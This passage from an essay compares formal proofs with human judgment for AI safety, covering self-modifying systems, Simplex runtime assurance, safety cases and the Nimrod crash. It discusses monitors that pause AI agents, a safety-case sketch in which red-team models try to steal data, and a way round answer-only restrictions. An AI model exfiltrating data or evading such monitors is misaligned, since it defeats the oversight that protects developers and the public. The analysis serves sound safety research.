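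The result also holds for less demanding definitions. Even if a system only has to give probabilities within 25 percentage points of the truth, as long as it always finishes its work, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99 percent but that the system always declines to answer about. Limiting the size of the problem does not help much either. For some search problems with *T* possible positions, a safe and trusted system needs nearly *T* steps, while a person needs only a short proof.

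These results hardly affect most designs. "Safe" here means truthful, and a truthful system could still help someone build a weapon. "General" is defined so strictly that a single failure disqualifies a system. A grid controller that declines to answer trick questions about itself loses almost nothing. The problem would matter more for an AI system that has to certify software containing a copy of itself, and a separate verifier would be sensible in that case.

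### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that rewrite their own code. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version *x* into the next, Φ(x). Safety is preserved at *x* if

x is safe ⇔ Φ(x) is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program *x*, whether *x* keeps its safety status after a rule changes it. The proof assumes that the rule depends on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes that a program that never produces output is unsafe and stays unsafe under the rule. The result again follows from Rice's theorem, because some programs keep their safety status after the change and others don't.

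From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. The theorem does not establish this for particular systems, for the same reason that Rice's theorem does not. For example, a refund system might rewrite itself every night, while fixed code that it cannot alter caps each payment at £50. One proof about the cap covers every future version, even if the system's other behaviour never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this limits the system's ability to improve itself to some extent.

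The paper has a similar result about testing. If a tester examines a finite number of cases at each stage and passes any system that gets them all right, some series of systems will pass every time and always misbehave on a case outside the test. This is correct, but it applies to tests of behaviour, not to proofs, which can use the code to cover infinitely many cases. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one general AI system to supervise another only moves the problem, because the supervisor is just as hard to verify. A proof checker largely avoids this problem, since it can be small and never has to change.

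Designers of self-changing systems can restrict the changes, pause the system after each change until the new version passes a check, or accept a weaker guarantee. Pausing works only if the system waits for the check to finish. If a system updates itself once a week and starts running each new version immediately, a two-day check leaves it running unchecked for two days in every seven, or about 29 percent of the time.

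### Developers who do not use guarantees

A gatekeeper offers no protection against a developer who does not install one. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If nine of the ten developers adopt perfect guarantees, the total risk falls to the 1 percent contributed by the tenth, and better proofs for the nine cannot reduce it further. The benefit is much smaller if the developer who refuses is the reckless one. If nine developers each carry a 0.1 percent risk and the tenth carries a 5 percent risk, perfect guarantees for the nine reduce the total only from about 5.9 percent to 5 percent.

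Tegmark and Omohundro would require proofs, just as new drugs require official approval, and use hardware to enforce the rule. Omohundro later acknowledged that even small models on mobile phones may become powerful enough to cause harm, and controlling every phone would be much harder than controlling a few giant data centres.

Competition also works against the proposal. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicitly written software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks a user could easily get around a restriction that allows an AI system only to answer questions, by asking which action to take, passing the answer to a robot and repeating. Omohundro wants systems that accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs, but someone would have to stop people from using other systems.

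Ammann hopes that certificates will make agreements between rivals easier. For instance, a developer could prove that a computing cluster had not used more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would let the developer do this without giving away commercial secrets. This would help with declared clusters under a treaty that countries already wanted to sign, but ARIA itself has become less confident that an agreement on gatekeepers will come in time.

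### Neither proof nor present knowledge

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the demand for proof but think developers should stop anyway. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No." They say it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligent AI will be good, because people might be wrong about how the real world works, and they give Rowhammer as an example. Even if such a proof were possible, they think it would probably not be worth it, and they approve of society taking justified risks.

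They do not think this risk is justified. They believe an AI system grown by training will have drives only loosely related to what its makers intended, and that once it is superintelligent, everyone will predictably die. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where nobody would argue about faulty airbags. The demand for proof seems irrelevant to them because it suits a small risk that is hard to rule out, and they believe this danger is large and obvious.

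Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a halt does not rely on world models or specifications, so it avoids the objections to both. It depends on their claim that disaster is the default outcome, which Barak and others dispute. A lasting halt would also need the kind of worldwide enforcement that von Neumann thought nations would not accept. At some point, people would have to decide whether they knew enough to resume. Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for a proof before resuming, and they think a failed trial would kill everyone, so the decision would have to rest on judgment about evidence from weaker systems.

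## Can proof and judgment be combined?

Most working systems that rely on proof use it for one part and depend on people for the rest. The combination with the longest record is runtime assurance, in which an unverified controller may run a machine only while a simple, trusted one could still take over safely. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, explains that Simplex combines two algorithms to give a system the safety of one and the features of the other.

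### A backup that can always take over

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a fast one. They run the fast program first, with a time limit, and allow it only to rearrange the items. A small verified program then checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The whole system therefore sorts correctly whatever the fast program does. The restriction to rearranging is necessary because a program that always returned "1, 2, 3" would otherwise pass the check.

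Moving machines are harder, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Sha solves this by checking only whether the backup could still recover after the command.

Consider a warehouse robot that a neural network is driving towards a wall. The robot can gain or lose at most 2 metres per second of speed each second, so it needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of *v*. The backup controller does nothing but brake. Ten times a second, a monitor goes through these steps:

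1. It reads the robot's speed and its distance from the wall.
2. It calculates where the robot would be at the next check if the network accelerated as hard as possible.
3. It calculates whether the brakes could still stop the robot from there. If so, the network keeps control until the next check. If not, the backup brakes at once.

Suppose the network does accelerate as hard as it can.

| | Now | At the next check, at worst | Distance needed to stop from there | Result |
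|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 5.00 m away at 4.0 m/s | 4.59 m away at 4.2 m/s | 4.41 m | The network continues |
| Second check | 4.59 m away at 4.2 m/s | 4.16 m away at 4.4 m/s | 4.84 m | The backup brakes |

The robot stops 18 centimetres from the wall. A monitor that waited until the wall was close would have switched too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a car moving at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. No controller can prevent the crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

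Engineers must prove two things to guarantee that the robot never hits the wall. The first is that whenever the monitor leaves the network in charge, the robot will still be able to stop at the next check. The second is that the backup will stop the robot if it takes over then. Sha adds three requirements for the software. Faults in the unverified part must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the backup, both must run on time, and the backup must work despite every fault the designers have allowed for. Nobody has to prove anything about the network, so its makers can retrain it without a new proof.

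The guarantee still depends on a model. If dust on the floor reduces the braking from 2 to 1.5, the robot in the example hits the wall at about 2 metres per second. The designers could assume weaker brakes, but the backup would then interrupt the robot's work more often.

Deciding how many interruptions to accept takes judgment, as the US Air Force found with a system that stops F-16s from flying into the ground. The pilot is the unverified controller in this case. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the danger and radioed three times, but could not take the controls. Around the time of the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

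According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot had said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out when a pull-up counts as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. They based this threshold on when pilots became uncomfortable, which no proof could have established.

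Confidence in the backup can also come from experience. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler backup based on the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within limits that the backup can handle. Engineers trusted the backup largely because airlines had used its control laws for more than 25 years.

### When the AI system is an agent

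Simplex needs a backup that is safe to switch to and a boundary that the monitor can calculate. An AI grid controller that may act only with 17 minutes in reserve has both. For an agent on the internet, stopping is usually a good enough backup, but nobody knows how to calculate which harmless-looking request will break into someone else's server.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats adapting Simplex to language models as an open problem. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that designers cannot list all the ways such an agent might fail. Developers can still use Simplex's arrangement without its formal guarantees. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of the advice that language models give to industrial plants, has a separate program decide whether each proposed action is acceptable, but it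 does not claim those guarantees. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can also pause them, but nobody has proved that it catches every dangerous step.

Combining proof and judgment looks more promising when part of the agent's work can be calculated. *GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents that do engineering work, places a rules engine between the agents and validated algorithms that can do the critical calculations. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues want to use Simplex for cars and drones that run on large AI models. The model would propose actions, but its authority to carry them out would depend on the monitor.

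But the monitor often has to get its information about the world from another neural network. If that network leaves a pedestrian out of its list of nearby objects, the monitor can work correctly and still let the car drive on. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such networks output "unknown" when their confidence is low, so that the backup can take over early. This helps when the network has low confidence about a pedestrian, but not when it misses one with high confidence.

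### Writing down the whole argument

A proof about a switch covers only part of what makes a system safe. A safety case also sets out the rest. It starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, divides this into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, with an argument that the evidence is sufficient. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

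Suppose a company wants its AI system to run a town's batteries for six months. The company claims that the system will not cause a blackout, because the batteries will always hold enough charge to supply the town until a standby gas turbine starts.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| If the battery model is right, the reserve never falls below ten minutes | A machine-checked proof about the monitor and the backup controller | Nothing within this claim, if the proof checker is sound |
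| The battery model is right | A year of measurements | Whether next winter could be colder than any night in the data |
| The turbine always starts within ten minutes | Records of 60 starts, the slowest of which took eight minutes | Whether the turbine is still in the same condition |

The last row shows why evidence needs an argument. By the 3/n rule, 60 successful starts cannot rule out a failure rate of 5 percent. To claim a lower rate, the engineers need another reason, such as an inspection of the parts that wear out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI because it gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

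Safety cases are compatible with both philosophies. Dalrymple and colleagues call for them and accept theoretical or empirical support, provided the case quantifies the risk. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since helped write several sketches of safety cases for hypothetical systems. One, from January 2025, is an argument that an AI agent working inside an AI company will not leak secret data. The evidence would come from a test in which a red team builds models that try to steal the data. People would have to judge whether the red team tried hard enough and whether the safeguards would work as well in real use. Another, from May 2025, relies partly on the theory of debate, a training method in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers.

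Developers have begun to use the method on real models. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case review before the release of any model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, and for some large internal uses. OpenAI is letting Transluce read documents from its safety cases, and Anthropic's risk reports have much the same structure. Feakins and colleagues find that most of the published analysis is qualitative. They also doubt that formal proof can handle general-purpose neural networks, so for now the proved branches will mostly concern the ordinary software around a model.

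Their main complaint is that AI researchers write safety cases about the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence for its safety. An AI developer who says only that testers found nothing wrong leaves out most of what a safety case should contain.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment with no fire suppression system. Contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft eighteen months earlier.

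The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined that document in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The document had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. According to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The shuttle managers had also taken comfort from their successful flights.

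Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the aircraft's manufacturers wrote the safety case without the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft, few of whom knew the case existed. The case left 40 percent of the risks open or badly handled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. Haddon-Cave warns that people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to conclude that it is, and that elaborate diagrams make them more confident than the argument justifies.

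He still wanted to keep safety cases. In a passage quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), he concluded that a properly prepared one would have saved the aircraft. He recommended making them short, having the people who run the equipment help write them, and renaming them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk. On this view, a case should argue that particular risks are under control, not that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues' example for AI starts from the goal that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", the sort of starting point he warned about.

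Formal methods would have prevented one of these failures. A proof checker rejects an argument with missing steps no matter how tired the officials are, so nobody could have closed a formal case with 40 percent of the risks unresolved. But the checker would not have detected a risk that nobody had listed, and it would have accepted the premise that the pipes were safe if someone had included it.

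There is surprisingly little evidence about how well safety cases work. *Safety Cases*, a 2020 paper, still treated the choice of research methods for testing this as an open question. The Nimrod accident shows that a bad safety case can do harm, but not how often.

### People choose and machines prove

The third way to combine the two philosophies is to have people decide what a system must do and leave the proof to machines. Ammann's programme at ARIA is funding tools for two parts of people's work, elicitation and auditing. Elicitation tools help people state what they want, including things they know from practice but have never written down. Auditing tools look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions and show them to people.

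Suppose the town's only specification is that the reserve never falls below ten minutes. An auditor asks an AI system to find a controller that meets this specification but that the town would hate. It returns one that protects the reserve by cutting off the hospital every evening. The auditor adds a rule that the hospital always has power. The next controller never uses the batteries, which keeps the reserve full but makes it useless. The auditor adds a rule about how much power the batteries must supply, and so on.

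This is Lindblom's method of small steps, except that the mistakes happen in the world model instead of the real world. It has become more practical now that AI makes proofs easier to produce. But the search will find only behaviour that the world model includes, and the auditor has to recognise bad results, so a controller that slowly wears out the batteries might still be accepted.

AI can also help write the specification, though this needs care. Zheng and colleagues point out that a rule such as "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the speed, the weather and other conditions. An AI system can turn the rule into a valid formula that leaves out an important exception. They propose having people review such formulas, and keeping a record of which regulation each requirement came from and which tests, proofs and monitors depend on it. When a regulation changes,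 engineers can then find everything else that must change.

A proof can establish that the controller keeps to a reserve of ten minutes, but it cannot establish that ten minutes is fair, because that is not a technical question. A reserve of twenty minutes protects people who depend on medical equipment at home, but it costs more, and everyone who pays for electricity bears the cost. The interests of Ammann's programme include formal methods of bargaining for cases where the people affected disagree about such risks.

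ARIA aims for a small team to steer and audit the work of many more AI agents. Nobody has shown this on a large physical system. The closest success was on the xv6 kernel, a program whose purpose the two experts directing the agents already understood.

### Does the remaining judgment become the weakest part?

In the battery example it does. Suppose that before the proof, the company relied on tests of its software, and there was a 5 percent chance that the software claim was wrong. Let the chances for the battery model and the turbine be 1 and 2 percent. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is then at most

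5 + 1 + 2 = 8 percent.

A sound proof is worth having because it removes the 5 percent and leaves at most 3 percent, cutting the total risk by more than half. All the remaining risk comes from claims that people have judged. A better proof cannot reduce that risk, so the next month's work should go into those claims.

The proof could make matters worse if it led people to neglect the other claims. In this example they would have to become very careless, since the risk from the battery model and the turbine would have to rise from 3 percent to more than 8 percent. Complacency is most dangerous when the software was already a small part of the risk. If good testing had already reduced the software risk to 0.5 percent, the proof would reduce the total risk by only half a percentage point, and a small loss of attention elsewhere could cancel that gain.

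There is some reason to expect proofs to make people complacent. The Euclid language, for example, lacked error handling. Haddon-Cave says that safety cases gave the military a false sense of security, though those cases were not proofs. But the developers of seL4 publish their assumptions and test them, and Hobbs and colleagues insist that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. How a proof affects people's attention probably depends on the organisation, and an experiment could measure it. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same design containing the same wrong assumption, tell only one group that a proof covers the software, and count how many in each group find the mistake.

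A company can also make its assumptions harder to forget by naming, for each one, a measurement, a limit and a person who must act when the measurement passes the limit. The warehouse robot can record how far it travels every time it brakes, and slow down if the distance starts to grow. The battery company can compare the charge each morning with the model's prediction, and hand control to the backup if they differ by too much. This is still continual judgment, but with far fewer things to watch, most of which come from the proof. The method misses any assumption that people made without noticing, just as everyone who verified software before 2014 overlooked rowhammer. To catch those faults, people still have to notice that something looks odd and be willing to stop the system before they can explain why.
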